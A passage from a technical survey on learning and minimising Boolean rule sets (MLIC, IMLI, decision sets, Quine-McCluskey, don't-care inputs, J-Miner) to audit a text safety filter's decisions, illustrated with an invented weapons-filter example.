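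The solver's guarantee covers only the sampled decisions, and the invented sample has no inputs that neither name a weapon nor ask for instructions. Every term in the six-literal rule set contains both w and i, so the rules predict "allow" for all such inputs. If the filter blocks some of them, perhaps because they praise an attack, the same rule set would still be the proven optimum for this sample. Much like a prime implicant, the rule set has no literal that can be dropped without causing an error, but this holds only for the sampled inputs.

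### Why the problem grows, and how IMLI divides it

The number of clauses in the encoding grows roughly with the product of rule clauses, literals and examples. With five rule clauses, 200 literals and 30,000 examples split evenly between the labels, the encoding can reach about 15 million clauses.

MLIC often ran out of time on problems of this kind. Malioutov and Meel tested it on nine datasets with a limit of 2,000 seconds, and it reached the limit on five, including one with only 760 examples. The formulas it returned in those cases were not proven optimal, and their quality varied. On a dataset about online discussion of computer hardware, MLIC's formula had 4 literals and was 96.9% accurate, while RIPPER's had a median of 57.5 literals and was 96.8% accurate. On census data about incomes, MLIC was 75.5% accurate, about the same as always predicting the lower income band, while RIPPER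 was 85.2% accurate.

Ghosh and Meel (2020), in *IMLI*, found that solving time grew faster than the square of the problem's size. Many small problems should then take less time than one large one, and their method, IMLI, splits the examples into batches. The 2022 version by Ghosh and colleagues also learns one rule clause at a time. For a DNF rule set, it works like this:

1. Take a batch of 50 to 400 examples and solve a MaxSAT problem for a single term.
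2. Move to the next batch and solve again, but charge for each literal that differs from the current term instead of for each literal present. This discourages the solver from discarding what it learned on earlier batches.
3. Compute the cost of the new term on all the training data that remains. Keep it only if it is cheaper than the current one.
4. After the last batch, add the term to the rule set and remove the examples it covers.
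5. Start again on the remaining examples. Stop at k terms, when no examples remain, or when a new term covers nothing.

With 200 literals and a batch of 400 examples, each problem has about 41,000 clauses instead of 15 million. On a radar dataset of 351 examples, Ghosh and Meel reported that IMLI took half a second and MLIC 917 seconds. Across their datasets, IMLI's test accuracy averaged 1.12 percentage points lower than MLIC's.

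IMLI gives up global optimality for this speed. Each solver run can find the best term for one batch, but the final rule set may not be the best for the whole sample, or even close to it. IMLI is especially likely to miss rare kinds of block. Suppose that λ is 2 and the current rule set is w AND i AND NOT n. On the full sample, adding the second term increases the total penalty by three for its literals and reduces it by four for the two errors it corrects. If the two inputs it explains fall in different later batches, the term reduces the error penalty by only two in each batch, while changing the rules adds a penalty of at least three, so the solver may never propose the term.

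The guarantee about λ also doesn't hold for IMLI. On a Parkinson's disease dataset, Ghosh and Meel found that IMLI's rules became shorter as the penalty for errors rose, the opposite of what Malioutov and Meel proved for exact solutions. An auditor using IMLI can still try several values of λ, but can't assume that a higher value gives a more complete description. The 2022 paper also applies λ to literals instead of errors, so a high value there favours short rules.

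### Accuracy, size and running time

Ghosh and colleagues tested the 2022 version on 15 datasets, the largest with a million examples, and limited each training run to 1,000 seconds. The table shows median results for CNF formulas on some of these datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | RIPPER: accuracy, literals | IMLI: accuracy, literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 569 | 98.08%, 13 | 94.74%, 11.5 |
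| Diabetes | 768 | 77.14%, 6 | 78.43%, 23 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 82.39%, 32.5 | 82.12%, 17.5 |
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 84.37%, 115.5 | 81.20%, 30 |
| Connect-4 positions | 67,557 | 76.72%, 118 | 75.36%, 50.5 |
| Congressional votes | 131,072 | 97.12%, 132 | 96.69%, 15 |
| Labour contracts | 1,000,000 | No result in time | 90.91%, 24 |
| Credit risk | 1,000,000 | No result in time | 75.48%, 27.5 |

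IMLI's formulas were shorter than RIPPER's on nine of the 12 datasets that RIPPER could handle, and about one percentage point less accurate on average. On the labour contracts, most IMLI runs used the full 1,000 seconds. CORELS, an exact method for ordered lists of rules, also finished on the million-example datasets. It used only two literals on each, but was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than IMLI on one and 3.4 on the other.

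The choice between CNF and DNF can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. On the census data, IMLI's DNF rule sets were 84.28% accurate with 34.5 literals, nearly matching RIPPER's accuracy with less than a third of the literals. On the Connect-4 positions, switching from CNF to DNF lowered accuracy from 75.36% to 70.63%. An auditor who insists on the separate rules that DNF provides may therefore lose accuracy on some tasks.

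The team also ran the full encoding without batches. Fewer than 300 of 1,000 runs finished on each of three datasets, one of which had only 569 examples. On the two larger datasets, the encoding typically returned a formula with no literals, which gave every example the same label. This encoding could not find an exact answer for tens of thousands of examples within the time limit.

These figures all measure accuracy against true labels, and a filter's decisions could be easier or harder to summarise.

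IMLI minimises the total number of literals, so a rule set can contain one very long term alongside several short ones. *An Incremental MaxSAT-based Model to Learn Interpretable and Balanced Classification Rules* (2024) adapts IMLI to produce terms of more similar length. This would help an auditor who has to check each term by hand.

### SAT-based decision sets

The rule sets described so far contain rules only for "block", and anything they don't cover counts as "allow". To explain why the filter allowed a particular input, an auditor has to show that no rule matches it. A decision set has separate, unordered rules for both outcomes, so a single rule can explain an allowed input too.

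Yu and colleagues use a SAT solver to find the smallest decision set. They lay the rules out in a row of N positions, each holding either a literal or the outcome that ends a rule. Variables track which examples still satisfy the current rule at each position. Clauses require every example to satisfy at least one rule and no rule with the wrong outcome. The solver tries N = 1, then N = 2 and so on, and the first N with a solution is the minimum size for a perfect match. A MaxSAT version allows errors but penalizes them, as MLIC does.

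The comparison of these methods used 1,065 training sets, with a limit of 1,800 seconds each. The version that looked for a perfect match for both outcomes at once solved 196. With errors allowed and the highest penalty on size, the MaxSAT version solved 1,024, compared with 1,048 for RIPPER and 802 for an early version of IMLI limited to one rule clause. The MaxSAT version's decision sets had an average size of 4.18, compared with 35.14 for RIPPER.

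The decision sets were short partly because more than 400 of them had a size of one, which means that they assigned the same outcome to every input. On the datasets that all the tools could solve, the short decision sets averaged 67.42% accuracy and RIPPER averaged 80.50%. For a filter that blocks very little, a decision set of size one would label every input "allow", so it would have high fidelity but be useless in an audit.

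*A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) generates individual rules first, then selects the smallest collection that covers all the examples. This scaled better than earlier SAT-based methods. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares decision sets with decision lists, in which the first rule that applies determines the outcome. Sets did better when the rules had to match the data perfectly, and lists when some errors were acceptable. Lists are less suitable for an audit because the meaning of each rule depends on all the rules before it.

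### Column generation

Another exact approach gives each possible term its own variable and uses an optimiser to choose among them. The number of terms makes this difficult. For each predicate, a term can include it, include its negation or leave it out, so four predicates give 81 possible terms and 40 give about 12 quintillion.

Column generation, the method behind CGXplain, works with a small pool of terms instead of listing every possible term. Its linear program may select fractions of a term, and the solution assigns a value to correcting each example. A second optimisation, the pricing problem, uses these values to search for a term outside the pool that would lower the linear program's objective.

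If an exact search of the pricing problem finds no such term, the linear program's objective value is a lower bound on that of every possible rule set. The user can then tell how far a given rule set might be from the optimum, which isn't possible with IMLI. In practice, the pricing problem is often too hard to solve exactly. Dash, Günlük and Wei applied column generation to Boolean rules in 2018 and, according to Yu and colleagues, solved the pricing problem heuristically on large datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2025 method for large datasets whose pricing problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. That method uses a fast search based on decision trees instead.

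The objective also differs slightly from MLIC's, because Dash, Günlük and Wei count a wrongly covered example once for every term that covers it. In an audit, if two rules covered an allowed input, it would count as two errors. This discourages overlapping mistakes, but the objective no longer measures fidelity directly.

### Exact learners in 2026

Researchers are still developing exact methods. *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths* (2026) applies SAT to decision trees. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) uses an integer program for DNF rule sets, with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers.

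They minimise errors plus a penalty for each literal, much like MLIC, but they treat the two labels differently. For a positive example, the program must track whether any term covers it. For a negative example, it only has to check that every term contains a literal that is false of the example, which needs no variables beyond those that choose the literals and record errors. In the running example with two terms, a direct formulation would have 1,216 yes-or-no variables. Theirs has 16, one for each literal in each term, and the constraints force the remaining variables to take whole values.

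On nine public datasets with up to 8,124 examples, the method averaged 98.97% accuracy, and no competing method was more accurate on any of them. A SAT-based learner from 2025 averaged 97.54% and RIPPER 94.33%. The time limit ranged from 30 seconds to two hours, depending on the dataset.

The census data was again much harder. On the full version, with more than 48,000 examples, the solver's accuracy after 15 minutes was 76.07%, the same as always predicting the lower income band. After two hours it was 80.28%. When Pammer and colleagues gave the solver RIPPER's rules as a starting point, it reached 84.75% in five minutes and 85.17% in two hours. Removing 70% of the literal choices that RIPPER had left unused raised the two-hour result to 85.52%, more than one percentage point above RIPPER alone.

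Approximate algorithms, like exact search, can provide guarantees. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate algorithms that provably achieve a certain level of coverage, and reports average coverage more than 2.5 times that of the next best method. This guarantee could suit an auditor who is more concerned about blocks the rules fail to reveal than about a few extra literals.

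In a filter audit, the auditor partly controls the sample size and the number of predicates. Results on small datasets suggest that, with a few thousand inputs and a few dozen predicates, an exact solver could produce a good rule set and sometimes prove it optimal. With a larger sample, it would be sensible to fit rules greedily to the filter's decisions and then improve them with an exact solver.

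## How can a rule set be shortened, and what can be lost?

MLIC and IMLI keep rules short while learning them from sampled decisions. Other methods, such as NN2Rules and the full truth table, extract the rules before any shortening and can produce thousands of them even for a small network. An auditor can then look for a shorter equivalent formula, one that gives the same prediction as the original rules for every combination of predicate values. If the result is still too long, the auditor can allow different predictions for combinations that seem unimportant, but this can remove something the auditor needed to find.

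### Prime implicants and the Quine-McCluskey method

Suppose an extraction method has gone through the invented weapons filter one combination at a time and returned three terms, with 12 literals in total:

1. w AND i AND NOT f AND NOT n
2. w AND i AND f AND NOT n
3. w AND i AND f AND n

The standard way to shorten such a list, which Quine and McCluskey developed in the 1950s, relies on prime implicants. A prime implicant is a term that guarantees a formula is true, but no longer does so if any of its literals is removed. Any term in a DNF formula can be reduced to a prime implicant by removing literals, without changing the formula's predictions. At least one of the shortest equivalent formulas therefore consists entirely of prime implicants.

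The first step is to list all the prime implicants. If two terms differ only in whether one predicate is negated, that predicate makes no difference, and the terms merge into one without it. Terms 1 and 2 merge into w AND i AND NOT n. Terms 2 and 3 merge into w AND i AND f. Terms 1 and 3 differ in two predicates, so they don't merge, and neither do the two new terms.

The second step is to choose the fewest prime implicants that cover all the original terms.

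| Extracted term | Covered by w AND i AND NOT n | Covered by w AND i AND f |
|---|---|---|
| w AND i AND NOT f AND NOT n | Yes | No |
| w AND i AND f AND NOT n | Yes | Yes |
| w AND i AND f AND n | No | Yes |

Only w AND i AND NOT n covers the first extracted term, and only w AND i AND f covers the third. Both prime implicants are therefore essential, so every equivalent set of prime implicants includes them. The shortened rule set has two terms and six literals, and it agrees with the extracted rules on all sixteen combinations.

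The choice is harder when no prime implicant is essential. Take a rule set that predicts "block" when at least one of three properties a, b and c holds, but not all three. It has six prime implicants, each of which joins one property to the negation of another. Three are enough:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT c) OR (c AND NOT a)

But someone who started with (a AND NOT b) and (b AND NOT a) would need two more terms, and might add (a AND NOT c) and (c AND NOT a). Deleting any of these four terms would change which inputs satisfy the formula, so removing redundant terms one at a time would never reach the three-term version. Finding it requires a search over combinations of prime implicants.

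### Covering as a MaxSAT problem

Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva (2015), in *SAT-based formula simplification*, used SAT-based tools for both steps. If the formula is already in DNF or CNF, a MaxSAT solver does the covering step. For a DNF formula, each prime implicant has a variable that is true if the implicant stays in the rule set.

- Each extracted term has a hard clause. The solver must keep at least one prime implicant whose literals all appear in that term.
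- Each prime implicant has a soft clause in favour of dropping it. With a weight of 1, the solver minimises the number of terms. With a weight equal to the prime implicant's length, it minimises the number of literals.

In the running example, let p₁ stand for keeping the term (w AND i AND NOT n) and p₂ for keeping (w AND i AND f). The hard clauses are p₁, (p₁ OR p₂) and p₂. The soft clauses are NOT p₁ and NOT p₂, each with weight 3. The hard clauses force the solver to keep both prime implicants, so the total penalty is 6. Unlike in MLIC, the terms already exist before the solver runs, and most of the work is in listing them.

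These hard clauses can be stricter than equivalence requires. For example, in the extracted rules (f AND i) OR (NOT f AND w) OR (i AND w), the last term is redundant because when i and w are both true, the first term applies if f is true and the second applies if f is false. But the only prime implicant whose literals all appear in the last term is that term itself, so the solver has to keep it. This problem doesn't arise if every extracted term fixes the value of every predicate, as in the running example.

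The team's method for other kinds of formula avoids the problem and also works on DNF. It starts with the original formula, such as w AND i AND (f OR NOT n), and adds the negation of every prime implicant:

w AND i AND (f OR NOT n) AND (NOT w OR NOT i OR n) AND (NOT w OR NOT i OR NOT f)

No input satisfies this combination, because any input that satisfies the original formula also satisfies at least one prime implicant and so violates that implicant's negation. The task is to find the smallest set of negations that keeps the combination unsatisfiable, since the matching prime implicants then cover everything the original formula covers. Both negations are necessary here. If the first were removed, an input with w and i true and f and n false would satisfy the rest, and if the second were removed, an input with all four true would.

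Finding a smallest unsatisfiable subset is generally harder than MaxSAT, because checking a proposed subset requires proving that no input satisfies it, while a proposed MaxSAT solution can be checked by going through the clauses. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore prefer MaxSAT for DNF and CNF. For other formulas, they save work by first identifying the essential prime implicants, which belong to every solution. Finding all k of them takes k + 1 solver calls, whereas the usual approach tests every prime implicant separately.

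### The 2015 tests

The team compared its program with Espresso, a 1984 minimiser for circuit design. Espresso normally works heuristically. It expands terms into prime implicants, removes redundant ones, shrinks the rest and expands them again in other directions. Fišer and Schmidt describe its results as optimum or near-optimum, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest formula. The 2015 tests instead used an exact version that follows the Quine-McCluskey method. Each program had an hour per formula.

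| Formulas | Number | Solved by the SAT-based program | Solved by Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in DNF | 3,744 | 3,740 | 3,731 |
| Formulas from splitting Boolean functions into parts | 4,815 | 4,744 | 4,748 |
| Algebra problems with 252 or 360 variables | 83 | 63 | 0 |

Both programs solved nearly all the circuit problems, but the SAT-based one was up to 10,000 times faster. The other two groups were not in DNF, so another tool had to convert them for Espresso. The conversion worked well for the second group, where Espresso did slightly better than the SAT-based program, but failed for every algebra problem.

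These results are 11 years old and come from circuit design and algebra. None of the formulas described a trained classifier. The results suggest that exact minimisation can be feasible with a few hundred predicates, though the number of predicates is not the only thing that makes a formula hard to minimise.

### How hard it is to find the shortest rules

Liem and Dubslaff (2026) point out in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* that a formula can have exponentially many prime implicants. Sometimes all of them are essential. Suppose a filter checks for 11 warning signs and blocks when at least six are present. Every choice of six signs is an essential prime implicant, so the shortest DNF has 462 terms and 2,772 literals. One of TREPAN's m-of-n tests would express the same policy in a single condition. A minimised rule set can therefore be long because DNF suits the policy badly,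 even if the policy is simple.

Finding the shortest formula is also computationally hard. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues gave a simple proof in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table* that finding the fewest terms is NP-complete even when the full truth table is available. The table doubles in size with each added predicate and has about 1.1 trillion rows for 40 predicates. The problem does become tractable if very few terms are enough, roughly the square root of the number of predicates.

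When the input is a DNF formula instead of a table, the problem falls in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder still. The task is to decide whether a shorter formula agrees with the original on every input, and checking even one candidate can be as hard as SAT. Umans proved in 1998 that DNF minimisation is among the hardest problems in this class. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2008) extended the result to formulas of any shape, but its proof relied on a minimiser for some intermediate answers. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) removed that dependence with a proof discovered by the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1, settling a question that had been open since at least 1979.

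The usual shortcut is greedy covering, which repeatedly picks the prime implicant that covers the most uncovered combinations. In the example with a, b and c, each prime implicant covers two of the six blocked combinations. A greedy algorithm could pick a AND NOT b and then b AND NOT a. No single prime implicant covers both of the remaining combinations, so the algorithm would finish with four terms instead of three.

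Greedy covering returns at most the minimum number of terms times a factor that grows with log N, where N is the number of rows in the truth table. For 16 predicates, the factor is about 12. Allender and colleagues constructed cases in which greedy covering exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows this way. When the input is a DNF formula instead of a truth table, even a rough approximation can be hard to compute. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some \Sigma_2^p minimization problems*, showed that for several versions of the problem, getting within a factor of about the cube root of the problem's size, or in some cases its square root, is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

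These are worst-case results, and many practical formulas are much easier. Later tools extend the range in different ways:

- *DenseQMC* (2023) speeds up the first step of the Quine-McCluskey method for functions with many blocked combinations.
- Calò and Levy (2023), in *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers*, look for the shortest formula of any shape. Their solver handles formulas that include "for all" and "there exists", and it was much faster than checking candidates one by one. They tested it on formulas with up to 20 symbols.
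- Averkov, Emdin and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifier*, gave up on finding the minimum, which they consider hopeless for circuits with hundreds of inputs. Their program replaces small pieces of a circuit with smaller equivalents from a database. It cut one collection of circuits by an average of 30%.

If the formula didn't have to be in DNF, the running example could be written as w AND i AND (f OR NOT n), which has four literals instead of six. However, the auditor would lose the separate rules that make DNF easy to check.

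### Don't-care inputs

Circuit designers can often get a shorter formula by marking some input combinations as don't-cares, meaning the formula may give either answer on them. The simplifier treats these inputs as blocked when it lists prime implicants, which allows broader terms, but it doesn't require the chosen terms to cover them.

In the running example, only two of the requests for weapon instructions have both a fictional frame and a news or history context. The auditor might decide that this combination is too rare to matter and mark it as a don't-care input. The third extracted term then no longer needs covering, so the hard clause p₂ disappears. The solver drops w AND i AND f and returns

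w AND i AND NOT n.

This halves the number of literals, but the filter blocks both of the inputs that the auditor set aside as don't-cares. The shorter rule therefore omits that the filter blocks news items framed as fiction. MLIC can return the same rule, but it counts the two inputs as errors. A simplifier counts no errors on don't-care inputs, so it would report a perfect match, and a reader of the audit could not tell that anything was missing.

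Don't-care inputs can also lead to a simplified rule that blocks requests the filter allows. If the auditor had instead marked news items without a fictional frame as don't-cares, the simplifier would have returned w AND i, which blocks 28 such requests in the sample.

The technique is safe when the combinations cannot occur. Liem and Dubslaff give the example of an email program that can encrypt messages with exactly one of Caesar, AES or RSA. Messages take a long time to decipher if the method is AES or RSA. A simplifier that ignores dependencies between the options also returns terms that apply only to impossible settings, such as Caesar with encryption switched off. Once those terms are removed, a single rule explains every slow case: encryption is on and the method is not Caesar. The rule is exact because no possible setting is an exception to it.

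An auditor could reasonably mark "under 50 words" together with "over 500 words" as a don't-care combination, because no input can be both. It would not be reasonable to do the same for an unusual mixture of fiction and news, because people trying to evade a safety filter look for rare inputs.

The riskiest choice is to treat every unobserved combination as a don't-care input. With 40 predicates, a sample of 10,000 inputs would cover at most about one combination in 110 million. Kanakia, Nazemi and colleagues note in *ESPRESSO-GPU* that don't-care inputs typically far outnumber the rest when engineers apply logic minimisation to neural networks.

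Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, tested this choice on randomly generated functions. They gave Espresso part of a truth table, marked the rest as don't-care inputs and measured how often the resulting formula was right. These are the averages for functions of 15 variables, of which up to eight mattered:

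| Rows observed, out of 32,768 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% |
| 4,000 | 100% |

Espresso's formula is built to match every observed row, so a perfect match on the sample could accompany overall accuracy anywhere from 65% to 100%. On functions of 20 variables, of which up to 15 mattered, accuracy was only 57.1% with 32,768 observed rows, compared with about 50% for guessing. A real filter probably behaves more regularly than a random function, so these figures may be too pessimistic for an audit. They still show that a simplifier's choices on unobserved inputs are not evidence of what the filter does there.

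With complete truth tables for 20 or 21 variables, the team's implementation of Espresso did not finish within three hours. Their own method, which runs Espresso on a few variables at a time and combines the results, did finish, but its accuracy was 91.8% and 90.4%, so it was no longer exact even on the rows it was given.

An auditor who uses don't-care inputs should list them beside the rules and also run the simplifier without them. In the running example, comparing the two rule sets would reveal the missing term, w AND i AND f. Including that term makes the rule set three literals longer.

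### What an equivalence proof covers

An auditor can prove that a short rule set is equivalent to a long one by using a SAT solver to search for a combination of predicate values on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the two rule sets are equivalent on every combination, including those missing from the sample. This doesn't prove that the short rules match the source classifier, because the solver compares them only with the extracted rules and never runs the classifier.

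Equivalent rule sets have the same fidelity, the same invented blocks and the same hidden blocks, so minimisation preserves every mistake the extraction method made. It can also make a mistake harder to isolate. Suppose the extraction method wrongly added a fourth term, w AND i AND NOT f AND n, to the earlier list. This term covers the 28 allowed news items. The four terms would merge into w AND i. Fidelity on the sample would stay at 90.7%, and the equivalence proof would be correct, but the merge would replace one bad rule and three rules with no counterexamples in the sample with a single unsound rule.

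An auditor should therefore keep the original terms and retest each shortened rule against the filter. Inputs that match w AND i but differ in f and n would quickly expose the problem.

Jaakkola describes the smallest equivalent formula as an optimal explanation of a classifier's behaviour on all inputs, but this assumes that the classifier is itself a formula. The description could apply to a filter built from logic, such as GateWatch, where pruning acts on the filter's own circuit. For a neural filter, the auditor can minimise only the extracted formula, and simplifying that formula cannot show whether it describes the filter correctly.

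## What can the rules refer to when the classifier reads text?

Before any of these methods can learn or shorten a rule, the auditor has to choose its predicates. The invented weapons filter had four ready-made ones, such as "asks for instructions". A real filter receives a string of tokens, which the auditor has to turn into yes-or-no properties. These can be based on words, groups of related words, concepts that a person or a language model assigns to each text, or readings of the filter's internal activity. The choice of predicates limits how closely any rule set can match the filter, whichever solver is used.

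### Words

The simplest option is one predicate per word or token, which is true if the text contains it. Anyone can check such a predicate without running a model. But nearly all words are rare. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) uses a collection of tweets about airlines with a vocabulary of 5,183 words, of which the average tweet contains about nine. A rule about one word applies to few texts, so a word-based rule set has to be long to explain many decisions. The same problem arose for *J-Miner* with news headlines, where only 24 words appeared in at least 3% of the 2,400 headlines used to build the rules.

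Single words also lose the context that gives them meaning. A predicate for "haircut" is true of both a question about a barber and a request to conceal risky assets. This affects the rules that Sushil and colleagues extracted from their newsgroup classifier. One rule for electronics had nine conditions, eight of which required a word to be absent. The absence of "medication" helped to rule out medicine, and the absence of "key" helped to rule out cryptography. Another rule assigned posts to medicine partly because of "don", a fragment the software created by splitting "don't". A filter's equivalent might be a rule that blocks texts that contain "mix" but not "kitchen" or any of seven other words, which an auditor would struggle to compare with a written policy.

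### A ceiling on fidelity

A rule set can't separate texts that have identical predicate values, and this limits its fidelity. Suppose that 1,000 texts share one combination of values and the filter blocks 900 of them. A rule set must make the same prediction for all 1,000, so even the best choice, "block", is wrong about 100 of them.

The same argument applies to each combination. Let q(x) be the list of predicate values for input x. For each possible list v, the best available answer is the filter's more common decision, so

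fidelity ≤ Σ_v max[ P(q(x) = v and c(x) = 1), P(q(x) = v and c(x) = 0) ].

A DNF formula can assign any output to any combination, so a rule set with enough terms reaches this ceiling. A limit on the number of literals may keep the rule set below it.

Rule-learning researchers call this the equivalent points bound. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the CORELS paper, proves it for ordered lists of rules and uses it to discard candidates that cannot beat the best list found so far. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) states the same bound for trees. The bound holds for any fixed method that uses only the predicate values, including a neural network.

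In the running example, the four predicates separate the filter's decisions perfectly. Removing one limits how closely any rule can match those decisions, and how much depends on the predicate.

| Predicates available | Unavoidable errors in 300 inputs | Ceiling on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| w, i, f and n | 0 | 100% |
| w, i and n | 2 | 99.3% |
| w, i and f | 28 | 90.7% |
| w, f and n | 52 | 82.7% |

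The auditor needs f to separate the two blocked items that mix news and fiction from the 28 allowed news items, and needs i to tell a request for weapon instructions from any other mention of a weapon.

With a mixed combination, a rule set also cannot be both sound and complete. A rule that covers the 1,000 texts is unsound because it predicts a block for the 100 that the classifier allows. Without such a rule, the set is incomplete because it misses the 900 that the classifier blocks.

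An auditor can compute the sample's ceiling before running a solver by grouping the texts by predicate values and counting the less common decision in each group. A low ceiling is a clear warning, but a high one may mean little, because with 40 predicates nearly every text may have its own combination of values. If every text does, the ceiling is 100% even when the predicates are unrelated to the filter's decisions.

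An auditor can look for another predicate in the largest mixed groups. Suppose the auditor reads the 1,000 texts and finds a property that holds for 80 of the 100 allowed texts and only 20 of the 900 blocked ones. Adding it as a predicate splits the group in two and cuts the unavoidable errors from 100 to 40. Adding a predicate never lowers the ceiling, but an irrelevant one doesn't change it.

### Groups of words

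To address the rarity of single words, Ramon and colleagues combined them into groups they call metafeatures. Two of their nine datasets contained text, and the other seven recorded behaviour such as film viewing, purchases and Facebook likes.

Their method starts with a table that has one row per text and one column per word. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, L and R, with no negative entries. R gives every word a weight in each of k groups, and the method assigns each word to the group where its weight is largest. A text's value for a group is the total weight of its words in that group, divided by the number of different words in the text. A decision tree at most five tests deep then imitates the source classifier, a logistic regression, by comparing these values with thresholds. Each comparison is a predicate, such as "many words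 from the group containing *engine*, *wing* and *runway*".

Averaged over the nine datasets, the groups raised fidelity by 6.05 percentage points. Most of this came from two behavioural datasets, where the gains were 17 and 20 points. On the text, they made almost no difference:

| Dataset | Fidelity with words | Fidelity with groups | Stability with words | Stability with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
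| Airline tweets | 90.53% | 90.79% | 33.13% | 17.66% |
| Newsgroup posts | 96.38% | 96.11% | 26.48% | 15.78% |

Stability measures how much the features in the rules overlap across runs on different resamplings of the training data. Grouping the words roughly halved stability on both text datasets, partly because each run also forms new groups.

Fidelity on the newsgroup data overstates how well the trees reproduce the classifier's behaviour. The classifier's task was to recognise posts about atheism, which made up 4.24% of the data, so a tree that never predicted "atheism" would also match about 96% of the classifier's decisions. The F-score, which combines precision and recall for the atheism class, was only 32.68% with words and 27.67% with groups.

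People can also define the groups. Ramon and colleagues used ready-made categories for two behavioural datasets. For Facebook likes, rules using the categories reached 77.66% fidelity, compared with 75.08% for individual pages and 81.73% for the computed groups. For films, the categories did worse than individual titles. Categories that make sense to a person don't necessarily follow the distinctions a classifier has learned. The team assumed that people could interpret the computed groups but did not test this.

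### Concepts labelled by people or models

A predicate such as "asks for instructions" describes what a text means, whatever words it uses, so someone has to judge whether it holds for each text. People can do this for a small sample, but 10,000 texts and 40 predicates would require 400,000 judgments, so researchers increasingly give the task to language models.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević et al., 2025) used adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and replies that counter it. Social scientists compiled the adjectives, starting from published descriptions of such speech. A language model scored how well each adjective fitted a text, and a small classifier used the scores to make the decision. Language models can answer the same prompt differently, so the team designed a score that comes out the same every time. They also penalised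 the classifier for using many adjectives, to keep each explanation short.

The method averaged an F-score of 0.69 across five datasets and beat the most recently published results on four of them. Adding the text representation of an ordinary language model improved performance by 1.8% on average. The adjectives therefore captured much, but not all, of the information that mattered for the task.

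This classifier predicted true labels rather than another model's decisions, so the experiment did not measure fidelity. An auditor could adapt the method by replacing the true labels with a filter's decisions and turning each score into a yes-or-no predicate. If the concepts came from the operator's policy, the resulting rules would be easy to compare with that policy. But the filter may respond to something that no policy mentions, such as an unusual format. Texts with the same policy concepts would then get different decisions, which would lower the maximum fidelity the rules could reach.

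Model-labelled concepts also bring a second model into the audit. "Aggressive" would mean that a particular language model gave the text a high score for that adjective. If that model mislabels sarcasm or slang, an auditor could blame the filter for the labelling model's mistake. People could catch some of these errors by checking a sample of the labels.

### Readouts of internal activity

An auditor with access to the filter's weights can look for predicates in its internal activations. This seems promising because the filter has already turned the text into the activations its decision depends on, but it is difficult to give them names that a person can understand.

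A language model keeps a list of numbers at each token position. Each layer reads the list and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Middle layers use different coordinates from the last layer, so converting their lists directly often gives nonsense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this difference.

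They calculated how a small change to a list at a given layer would alter the final lists at the same position and later ones. Averaging these rates of change over a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer. For activity h at that layer, the lens computes

token scores = U · norm(J · h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that converts final lists into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activity tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later.

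Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool, in part because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. They describe extensions for longer phrases, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists this as a limitation. This limitation could matter for safety filters, since concepts such as "synthesis route" need more than one token.

The names are also approximate. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat J as the best linear approximation to the later layers for small changes, and analyse its bias when it is used to approximate those layers more generally. They found that a modified lens read out the correct intermediate concepts considerably more often than the original, so the original's readout must sometimes be wrong.

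### How J-Miner builds its rules

*J-Miner*, published in August 2026, turns these readouts into predicates for rules about text classifiers. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million parameters, which the developers trained separately for each task and then froze. The method has five steps:

1. Read. At every token of the input text, apply the lens to the later layers (layers 14 to 22, plus the final layer without the lens) and keep the three highest-scoring tokens at each.
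2. Name. Convert the tokens to lower case. Discard very short fragments, words from the prompt and words that name the classes, such as "toxic". Each remaining name becomes a variable, which is on if the name appears anywhere in the text's readouts.
3. Select. Drop variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts. Rank the others by Δ, the difference between how often the variable is on for one decision and for the other, and keep the top 16.
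4. Fit. Learn a Boolean rule and a scorecard that imitate the classifier's decisions.
5. Test. Fix the variables and rules, then compare their answers with the classifier's on new texts.

If the classifier's two decisions count equally, the best rule using a single variable has a fidelity of ½ + Δ/2, where Δ is that variable's value in the step 3 ranking. For example, a variable that is on for 70% of the comments the classifier calls toxic and 10% of the others has Δ = 0.6, so a rule using only that variable can reach 80% fidelity.

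The Boolean rule joins at most five literals with AND and OR, using each variable at most once, as in w AND i AND (f OR NOT n). J-Miner searches the permitted formulas and picks the one with the highest fidelity on the texts used for fitting.

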